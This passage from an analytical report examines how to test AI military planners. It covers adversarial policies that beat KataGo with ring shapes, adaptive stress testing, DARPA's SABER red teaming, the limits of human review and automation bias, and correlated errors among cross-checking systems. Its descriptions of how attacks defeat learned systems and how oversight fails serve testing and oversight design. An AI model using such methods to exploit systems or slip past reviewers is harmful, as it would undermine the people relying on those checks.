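| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent came from a new flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The other attackers again used rings, with small differences in shape that people handle easily. The first two defences had largely stopped the attacks that KataGo trained against, but that training did not carry over to the variations.

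The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81 percent of its games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account, reports that another attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But searching for attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence, which limited how many attacks the team could prepare for.

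Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause of these weaknesses. A program that trains only against itself may have little incentive to explore positions that it evaluates wrongly on both sides. The same concern applies to a military planner trained this way. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might help, though the Street Fighter results give some reason for doubt. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

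Military testers should bring in a newly trained attacker after every repair, preferably from a team that did not work on the repair. They can also judge robustness partly by how much computing it takes to train a winning attacker, as Tseng and colleagues do. A commander learns more from a report that an opponent with a copy of the planner and a week of computing can cut the planner's win rate from 78 percent to 30 percent than from a report that the planner passed red-teaming.

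Later research has shown that testers can easily stop too early. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers for each agent they tested on simulated control tasks, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The attackers made small changes to what the agent observed. Training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent often produced weak ones against another, so a tester who reuses a few settings that worked before may conclude that a vulnerable agent is robust.

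People can also still beat KataGo with a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, played it in a three-game match, starting each game with an advantage worth about 17 points. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), says he lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. He had prepared an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* later reported that he won the series. Going by the newspaper's account, Shin won the second game by protecting his lead and did not need to exploit a blind spot in KataGo.

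### Searching for likely failures

A planner can also fail through bad luck. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of chance events that ends in failure. A search program takes control of everything the simulator would otherwise decide at random, such as wind and breakdowns. At each step it chooses a disturbance, the system under test responds, and the simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. Reinforcement learning then steers the search towards sequences with a higher score. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to aircraft, the score has this form:

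score = R if the run ends in failure, or −d if it does not, + Σ log P(disturbance at each step)

R is a fixed reward, and d measures how far the run was from failing, which shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so more likely failures score higher. Suppose the brigade's crossing fails either if its bridge-laying vehicle breaks down (one chance in 50) on a foggy morning (one in 10) or if there is a one-in-10,000 flood. The natural logarithm of 1/500 is −6.2 and that of 1/10,000 is −9.2, so the breakdown in fog scores three points higher.

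Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They searched simulated encounters for failures, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 among three. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search then steered the encounters toward failure, so these figures are not accident rates. In about six million encounters simulated without such steering, the estimated failure rate for a later prototype was below two in 10,000.

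Some failures came from the system's logic. The three aircraft coordinated in pairs, and in rare cases all of them received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures required unusual pilot behaviour, such as steering against an instruction before obeying it. Lee and colleagues thought sudden, aggressive manoeuvres would be even rarer in practice than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. An error in the assumed probabilities can cause the wrong failure to be ranked first.

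A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one fails. Across 2,700 encounters, it found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. This approach would suit a planner whose recommendations no expert can judge, because testers would not need to know the best plan to search for battles that the planner's plan loses and the doctrinal plan wins.

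Testers need a simulator they trust and a definition of failure that a program can check. For two airliners, failure can be defined as coming within a set distance of each other. A brigade's plan might sacrifice a company to save the rest, so its testers would have to decide beforehand which losses count as failure. The search can also exploit simulator errors, just as a planner can, so someone has to replay each failure and check whether it could really happen. The enemy's decisions have no dependable probabilities, so testers can let a trained opponent make them and use stress testing for weather and breakdowns.

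*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) guides the search for failures with situations that specialists consider critical. For the brigade, an officer might name the hour when half the vehicles are across. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for settings where a learned policy plays badly and is faster than training an opponent.

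A search that finds no failure is weak evidence that none exists. When Lee and colleagues' search returned no near collision, they could not tell whether none was reachable or the search had missed one. Its runs also don't support a statistical bound like the one for random tests, because the search did not pick them at random. In the Go experiments, three of the attackers in the nine rounds did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look safer. The ninth attacker then beat all three versions, even when they searched deeply, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had simply got stuck.

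Testers can measure a search's sensitivity by hiding a known flaw in a copy of the planner. If the search misses that flaw, its failure to find others is no reassurance. Detecting it shows only that the search can find flaws of that kind.

### Human red teams

Automated searches usually stay inside a simulator. A human red team can also examine the planner's training data, the reports it receives and the people who use it. Someone may have tampered with the training records. An enemy may set out decoys so that the planner produces a plan that suits the reported forces but not the real ones. Its own users may also misuse it, for example when a staff officer keeps adjusting the estimate of enemy strength until the software recommends what the commander already wanted.

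DARPA is trying to build this capability through a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The agency says researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of corrupted training data, physical patches that fool image recognition, and model theft. But they usually tested these attacks in much more controlled conditions than a battlefield, and the agency considers the operational risks "largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, says in a DARPA article that there is no well-developed capability for assessing the AI-enabled battlefield systems already deployed. He is particularly concerned about enemies who combine several kinds of attack.

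DARPA's call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, covers ground and air autonomy. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the test systems include a ground vehicle and a drone, each with more than one type of sensor, and the red team has to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA will vary how much information attackers have about the systems to see how much access matters. It will also combine the selected contractors into one team, so cyber attack specialists can work alongside others. SABER should yield more evidence about machines that see and move than about planners, but planner tests could use the same arrangement.

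### Attacking a plan that is not in the manual

Experienced officers know how to defeat textbook attacks, for example by striking a brigade when half of it is across a river, or by waiting until it has committed its reserve. But when a plan involves forty feints in an unfamiliar order, they may attack the wrong part of it, or mistake an unusual move for a weak one, as Go masters did with AlphaGo's move 37. If they find no flaw, the plan may still have one that the usual countermeasures don't expose.

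An attacker does not have to understand a plan to defeat it. The program that beat KataGo was a poor Go player that found the ring by trial and error. Officers can also use trial and error if they play the enemy repeatedly instead of grading the plan on paper. Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion, thought Ataraxos had a large handicap in its match with Pim Niemeijer because only Niemeijer could adapt between games. A red team that gets one afternoon with a planner provides much weaker evidence than that match did.

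The best arrangement is probably to let a trained opponent find weaknesses and have officers examine them. An officer can reject an attack that depends on a battalion marching to the bridge in ten minutes, which no real battalion could do. Officers may also recognise the general idea behind an attack and find easier versions of it, as players did with the ring. The team should include people taught a different doctrine, since the enemy's commanders will have been taught one too.

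The Go results may overstate the danger in war. The attacking program played a huge number of games against an exact copy of its target, which an enemy army would rarely have, and it won few games against programs it had not trained on. A real enemy would also have few chances to try again, though one lost battle may be decisive. Secrecy would help, but it has to cover recordings of the system's exercises as well as its software. The Go expert learned the ring attack from game records, and an enemy might learn from such recordings how a planning system tends to act.

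## Review by commanders and staff

Red teams do most of their work before a system enters service. After that, the last check on a recommendation is usually an officer who accepts, changes or rejects it. Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight. They left the testing of supervision out of their review because it requires experiments on people. In such experiments, testers can test the reviewer as part of the system by feeding in recommendations and counting how many good and bad plans the reviewer accepts.

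### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to check a plan, information about its assumptions, the competence to judge it and the authority to reject it, and all four are harder to secure when the plan is novel.

An officer who has planned a dozen river crossings knows which facts matter in a standard one, such as the capacity of the bridge, and can check the plan quickly by looking at the few things that usually go wrong. To check the brigade's forty movements and feints, the same officer has to work out what each is for, and the software can produce another plan in the meantime. The feints may also depend on something nobody thought to ask about, such as how long the defenders' reports take to reach their headquarters.

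Reviewers become competent through experience, both with plans that people have tried and with the software itself. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading new models within 30 days of release. Officers may therefore have to judge a model's output before they have had time to learn how the model tends to behave.

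A major who thinks a strange plan is wrong may have no textbook to cite, only a feeling, and the general may ask why that should outweigh 10,000 simulated victories. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) report that an expert at their workshop compared having an AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. They warn that pressure to agree with the AI could sideline even the most experienced people.

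### Good plans lost and bad plans accepted

Suppose an AI planner makes 100 strange recommendations, of which 30 are better than the doctrinal plan and 70 are errors. Suppose also that careful reviewers accept 40 percent of the good plans and 10 percent of the errors, while hurried reviewers accept 90 percent of both.

| | Good plans accepted (of 30) | Errors accepted (of 70) | Share of accepted plans that are good |
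|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 12 | 7 | 63% |
| Hurried review | 27 | 63 | 30% |
| No review | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The hurried reviewers reject ten plans, so an inspector checking their records would see that they sometimes say no. But the plans they accept are no better on average than all the plans the software produced. The careful reviewers do much better, but they also reject 18 plans that would have beaten doctrine.

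Whether that price is worth paying depends on the cost of an error. If a good plan gains one unit compared with doctrine and an error loses c units, the totals are:

careful review = 12 − 7c

hurried review = 27 − 63c

Careful review does better than hasty review whenever c is more than about 0.27, so hasty review is better only when an error does fairly little harm. If c is more than about 1.7, even careful review does worse than ignoring the software and following doctrine every time. For a brigade that one bad plan could destroy, c might be far higher than 1.7.

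Commanders might tell the careful reviewers to be less strict, but this would also let more errors through. Psychologists separate a reviewer's strictness from the ability to tell good from bad, which they measure like this:

d′ = z(share of good plans accepted) − z(share of errors accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The careful reviewers' d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.0, and the hurried reviewers' d′ is zero. If the careful reviewers lowered their standard until they accepted 70 percent of the good plans, and their d′ stayed the same, they would accept 21 good plans and about 21 errors. To accept more good plans without accepting more errors, they would need more time, better information or better training.

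### The argument that creative plans cannot be explained in time

Hill and Blair argue in "Alien Oracles" that review by commanders and staff will fail for the most valuable recommendations. They expect advanced AI to make better judgements than people in some complex areas of war, because it finds patterns in more data and explores without being tied to precedent. But they claim that the more creative a judgement is, the less people can immediately understand it. They think explanations will not solve this, because an explanation simple enough to follow may have little to do with the calculation that produced the plan. They compare such an explanation to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which accounts for the presents in a satisfying way but is false. In wartime, nobody has time to check whether the explanation is true.

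A commander who cannot understand an AI system's plan has to accept it anyway, or reject it and risk defeat by an enemy who accepts such plans. Hill and Blair do not think training officers to be sceptical solves this, because scepticism takes time. They would base trust on results instead, with independently built systems checking each other's answers.

The first premise is a forecast based largely on games. The second, that solutions become harder to understand as they become more creative, is too strong. The brigade's plan without a reserve was easy to check even though it broke with doctrine. Nobody could judge the forty movements and feints, which followed the manual. Hill and Blair's example of Grant at Vicksburg also fits the premise badly, since Sherman understood the plan, disagreed with it, and went along because he knew and trusted Grant.

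Their examples are also all strange ideas that worked. Reviewers also face strange ideas that fail, such as the Stratego moves that exploited quirks of the program's own network and lost to other opponents. A commander can sensibly accept a strange plan without understanding it if 97 of every 100 such plans are good, but the same habit would be disastrous if only 30 were. The dilemma depends on the proportion of strange plans that are good, which nobody has measured for military planners.

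The third premise is the strongest, but a commander rarely needs to know how a network calculated its answer. Knowing what has to happen for the plan to succeed is more useful. The planner's developers could use simulations to find, for example, that the brigade usually wins only if half the defenders have moved to the wrong bank by the first evening. Officers can ask whether that is plausible, send a drone to count the defenders at dusk, and call off the crossing if too few have moved. This check works even if the network never represented the condition in a form people would recognise. It works less well for a plan that depends on hundreds of small conditions, and the condition may be wrong because it comes from a simulator.

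Explanations can also make review worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. The most effective designs got people to check the output independently. Fluent text can also mislead reviewers. In a November 2025 wargame experiment, language models that played a complete game without human help produced "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures", according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). An officer who read only the narrative might have missed the failures. The models followed the rules much better once the organisers had put the rules into a structured format.

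The time available for review depends on the decision. A crew facing incoming missiles has seconds, but a brigade planning two days of movements could spend a morning reviewing the plan.

Chivvis and Kavanagh gathered technology and regional specialists to discuss a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The specialists immediately asked how it worked and wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Hill and Blair cite the workshop as a finding that leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed their decisions, but the evidence is weaker than that, because no real system gave advice and Chivvis and Kavanagh report no decision times. The discussion also raised the opposite danger, that a group too confident in the machine would converge on its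 view.

### Teaching people what a system has learned

If a system repeatedly uses the same unfamiliar idea, people may be able to learn it before a battle. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

As AlphaZero considers a position, its network represents it as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, which they wrote as a vector v. They looked for the simplest vector that fitted examples of the idea:

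minimise ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … , subject to the constraints that define the concept

Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The constraints could describe a single position or a sequence of moves, so the method could find ideas that guide a plan. The researchers kept only vectors that contained information present in AlphaZero's games and absent from human games. They also required that another program with no knowledge of the idea could learn and use it.

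They then turned the ideas into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue their attack near the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in positions like these, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

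This is good evidence that people can learn some machine-made novelty, which counts against the strongest version of the "Alien Oracles" argument, but it does not show how much they can learn. The researchers had already filtered out ideas that another program could not learn, and they worked with four exceptional students. They also measured success by agreement with AlphaZero, which is sensible in chess because AlphaZero's strength is beyond doubt. Officers who learned to agree with a military planner might learn its mistakes too. For example, a Go student who had perfectly absorbed KataGo's judgement would have been confident that KataGo's ring of stones was safe just before KataGo lost it.

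An army could still use the approach. Suppose an AI planning system often fakes a withdrawal to draw out the enemy's reserve. Its developers could build a dozen exercises around that tactic, including some in which it fails, and have staff officers work through them before a deployment. An officer who then saw the tactic in a real plan would have some basis for judging it.

### Experiments on following machine advice

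Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) illustrates it with two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification software contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

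Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail in a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, and each person did this ten times. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

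People with the least background in AI were about 20 percent likely to change their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people who knew somewhat more and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Many participants had good reason to listen to it, since they had got only about 53 percent of their practice pictures right, barely better than chance.

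In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent.

That is encouraging, though it may not carry over to a plan that baffles experts. The cadets started out better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice pictures right against the civilians' 52 percent. The researchers adjusted for this, but an officer looking at forty feints may be closer to the civilians' position than to the cadets'. Kahn and colleagues also limited the comparison to the easier pictures, in which a careful viewer could check the advice. They left out the harder ones, which are a better model for a strange plan because a key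 feature was hidden and nobody could tell who was right.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of all trials, and Kahn and colleagues count these rejections as algorithm aversion. The number of trials suggests that the count includes people whose first answer was already correct, so the figure is weak evidence of distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a case of strong distrust, an earlier DARPA trial in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

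The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. In the experiment, that description had no connection with whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' trust as well placed, as it would be in ordinary life. If testers certify a planner based on tests with conventional river crossings, their approval may make staff less careful with a strange plan that the tests never covered.

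### What the Air Force experiments measured

The US Air Force's DASH experiments give the most detailed public picture of military staff working with machine-generated plans, though the software they tested speeds up familiar work. According to the Department of War, software in DASH-2 produced 30 times as many options for matching weapons to targets as human teams did, with comparable accuracy. A single company's software produced 6,000 or more solutions in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each would need at least 100 hours to review them.

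The officer therefore has to let the software choose what to show. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the work, describes two arrangements in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. A person in the loop helps create the decision. A person on the loop makes the final choice after the computer has produced and ranked all the recommendations. Someone on the loop can catch a bad plan at the top of the list but will probably never see a good one that the software ranked fortieth.

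Officers can quickly catch the DASH-2 software's mistakes about weather, such as choosing an infrared weapon for a target under cloud, because they know how cloud affects infrared sensors. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that he expects to need a person in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure plans are viable. The weather example supports his view that human review can catch familiar errors, but officers don't know which problems to look for in tactics that nobody has tried.

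Operators in DASH-3, where the tools produced whole courses of action, trusted the tools more as they used them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she was sceptical at first, but that outputs she considered "about 80% solutions" had increased her trust. More trust is an improvement only if people still reject bad plans, and the Air Force has not published how often its operators accepted them.

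Review can do harm when a tool is very accurate. The best software in DASH-3 produced valid plans 97 percent of the time. Suppose reviewers catch half of its errors but also reject 10 percent of its good plans. Out of 100 plans, they would stop 1.5 bad ones and lose 9.7 good ones. Review would then be worthwhile only if a bad plan does more than six times as much damage as the loss of a good one. That may often be true in war, but testers need to measure both rates to know whether review helps.

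In May 2026, the Air Force combined several of these tools in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, reports that operators evaluated the software as experts and looked for limitations in its logic. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could now finish five or six in that time. That leaves about ten minutes for each, including any checking. The developers sat directly behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve a tool, but it makes the operators less independent as judges of it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

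Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that future Air Force experiments will include ambiguous problems "when there is no perfect answer". Graders in DASH-3 marked plans as valid or invalid, which will be much harder to do with such problems.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

Kane and Chaudhry cite press reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. The campaign totalled 13,000 strikes over 38 days, according to Pentagon data. Kahn and colleagues, also drawing on press reports, write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it had taken before.

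None of these figures shows how long anyone spent reviewing a target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 20 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent almost half an hour on each of its targets. Staff may also have studied some of the targets long before the campaign began. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected fighters in Gaza, were probably wrong to suggest that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike.

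Critics think that review in the Iran campaign may have been inadequate. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their testimony was a warning rather than a measurement, and although a deadly strike on a school in Iran has added to the concern, it does not by itself show that AI helped choose the target or that a reviewer missed an error.

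Claims of success need the same caution. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, says an AI tool has "saved a lot of aircraft" in the campaign (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). He may be right, but nobody can check by rerunning the campaign without the tool.

In Epic Fury, software sped up the familiar staff work of finding and ranking targets. The campaign makes it urgent to learn how well people review targets at that speed. But because it did not test novel strategy, it provides no evidence about whether they can judge a plan that no person would have proposed.

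### Measuring review with planted errors

Testers can measure review directly by planting recommendations they know are wrong among the others and counting how many the reviewers catch. Horowitz and Kahn's surveys did roughly this with pictures of aircraft instead of plans. Real staff officers should take the test on the software they will use or on a close copy. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a high-fidelity replica of a military targeting system.

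Plans with obvious mistakes would make the test too easy. Testers can take an unfamiliar plan that performs well in simulation and break one part of it, for example by delaying a feint until after the crossing it was meant to protect. They can also reuse plans that exploited a simulator error before engineers fixed it, or plans that a trained opponent learned to defeat. Reviewers will find these plans strange in the same way as good unfamiliar plans, but the testers will know what is wrong with them.

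The trial also needs strange plans that are good, because reviewers who reject everything would catch every planted error. Good plans are harder to supply, but testers can get some from small problems with exact solutions and others from live exercises where the plans worked. For the rest, they may have to use plans that have performed well in several simulators and against a determined red team, and accept that a few are bad.

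If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their observed detection rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 78 to 97 percent. That range assumes that the 50 results are independent. If one officer reviews all of them, the test mostly measures that officer's ability, so testers should spread the errors across many people. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the testers planted.

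The share of errors in the trial also affects how alert officers are when they review plans. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who have approved 200 sound plans in a row may be less alert than those who find a mistake in every other plan. If the planner errs 2 percent of the time in service, a realistic trial with 50 errors needs 2,500 recommendations. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 417 hours, or 21 hours for each of 20 officers. This is a lot of staff time, but far less than a brigade would need for a few hundred practice battles.

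Testers should run the same problems with the staff alone, the software alone and the two together. The DASH-2 demonstrations compared human teams with human-machine teams, which shows whether the software helps the staff. Comparing the combined team with the software alone shows whether the staff's review adds anything. To check whether authority influences reviewers, testers can tell some of them that the general already likes the plan and see whether they reject fewer errors. They can also remove a good option from the list to see whether anyone notices, a kind of failure that Kahn and colleagues could not measure.

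Finally, reviewers should work under the time limits they will face in service, and testers should try several limits. The results might look like this hypothetical set:

| Time per plan | Planted errors caught | Good plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15% | 85% |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 85% | 65% |

At one minute, reviewers accept 85 percent of the good plans and 85 percent of the errors, so their review is worthless. At an hour they are fairly good. The number of reviewers an army needs then follows from the planner's speed:

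reviewers needed = plans per hour × hours per plan

If the planner sends 12 plans an hour and each takes an hour to check, the headquarters needs 12 reviewers working without a break. With only two reviewers, it can limit the planner to two plans an hour, or give each plan ten minutes and miss 40 percent of the errors.

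## Cross-checking with independently built systems

If an AI planner produces more plans than a headquarters can review, other machines could screen them first. Hill and Blair propose this for plans that commanders cannot understand in time. Several separately developed AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, analyse the same problem. If their answers match, the recommendation goes to the commander; if they conflict, a person looks for the cause, such as faulty data or a hidden bias in one of the systems. Hill and Blair call these checks "calibration by consensus" and "calibration by disagreement". They argue that without these checks, officers will either approve the machine's plans without scrutiny or slow it down to human speed.

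Cross-checking appeals to testers because it needs neither a test oracle nor an explanation of the plan, but it works only if the systems make different mistakes.

### The artillery analogy

Hill and Blair take the consensus gate from field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if independently calculated firing solutions match within a tolerance. Crews need the tolerance because even sound calculations differ slightly. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-40-3 Operation of M18 Cannon Gunnery* (1970) warned that hand calculations, which relied on approximations, would not necessarily agree with the computer's.

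The analogy holds for the calculation itself. Once the crew knows the positions of the gun and target, the type of shell and the weather, physics largely determines where to point the gun. Two crews can check their answers by comparing a couple of numbers, and an observer can see where the shell lands. But if both crews receive the same wrong coordinates, their answers will match and the shell will land in the wrong place.

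There can be many good plans for taking a town. One might use the bridge and another the ford. If there are 50 equally good plans and each of two systems picks one at random, they will match only 2 percent of the time, and the gate will refer the other 98 percent to a person. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes the same problem with voting among AI models: when many answers are possible, votes scatter instead of gathering on the correct one. If developers compared only broad features, such as the crossing site and the hour of the main attack, the systems would agree more often, but the brigade's forty movements and feints would go unchecked.

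### How much protection a second system adds

Suppose two systems each make an error on a share p of problems, and their errors have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. The chance that both err on the same problem is:

P(both err) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Even a modest correlation makes a large difference:

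| Error rate of each system | Both err, r = 0 | Both err, r = 0.3 | Both err, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 0.60% |

If each system has an error rate p of 5 percent and the correlation r between their errors is 0.3, the systems fail together almost seven times as often as independent ones would. When one system errs, the chance that the other does too is p + r(1 − p), or 33.5 percent. The second system therefore gets about two thirds of those problems right, compared with 95 percent if the errors were independent. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the systems. Cutting each system's error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent makes joint errors 25 times rarer if the errors are independent, but only about five times rarer if r is 0.3.

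The gate fails only when both systems recommend the same bad plan. If one sends the brigade into a minefield and the other sends it across a bridge that will collapse, both are wrong, but the gate will detect the difference. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but with thousands of possible plans, two wrong ones would rarely match by chance, which seems to favour the gate.

However, good plans rarely match by chance either. The share of approved plans that are bad is:

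bad share = s × P(both err) / ( s × P(both err) + g × P(both right) )

Let s be how often two wrong systems choose the same plan, and g how often two right systems do. Suppose p is 5 percent and r is 0.3, so both systems are right on 91.7 percent of problems. Because many good plans exist, two right systems choose the same one only a tenth of the time (g = 0.1). But both simulators have a flaw that lets vehicles drive through one another on the bridge, which leads the systems to the same bad plan in 60 percent of their joint errors (s = 0.6). About 10 percent of the plans that pass the gate will then be bad, twice the error rate of either system alone. These figures are invented, but they show that a match between two unusual plans can be a reason to look for a shared flaw.

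### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers tried a similar idea decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simplified anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

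Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Knight and Leveson found similar mistakes in programs from both universities. For instance, several students overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The researchers had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, and attributed the shared faults to hard parts of the problem rather than to ambiguous instructions. If some military problems are also hard for everyone, keeping contractors apart will not make their errors independent.

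The experiment counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed, so it measured joint error rather than agreement on the same wrong answer. It also used small programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

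In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, even when different companies' models had written them in different programming languages.

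Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs could always outvote it. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Cross-checking therefore works well against an error that only one system makes, but much less well against an error that most of the systems share.

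Testers can't easily prove that a set of systems is independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Joint failures would be so rare that testers could not run enough cases to count them.

### Correlated errors in AI models

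Recent studies have found the same problem in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. An army that buys the two best systems on the market may therefore get less independence than it expects.

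Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

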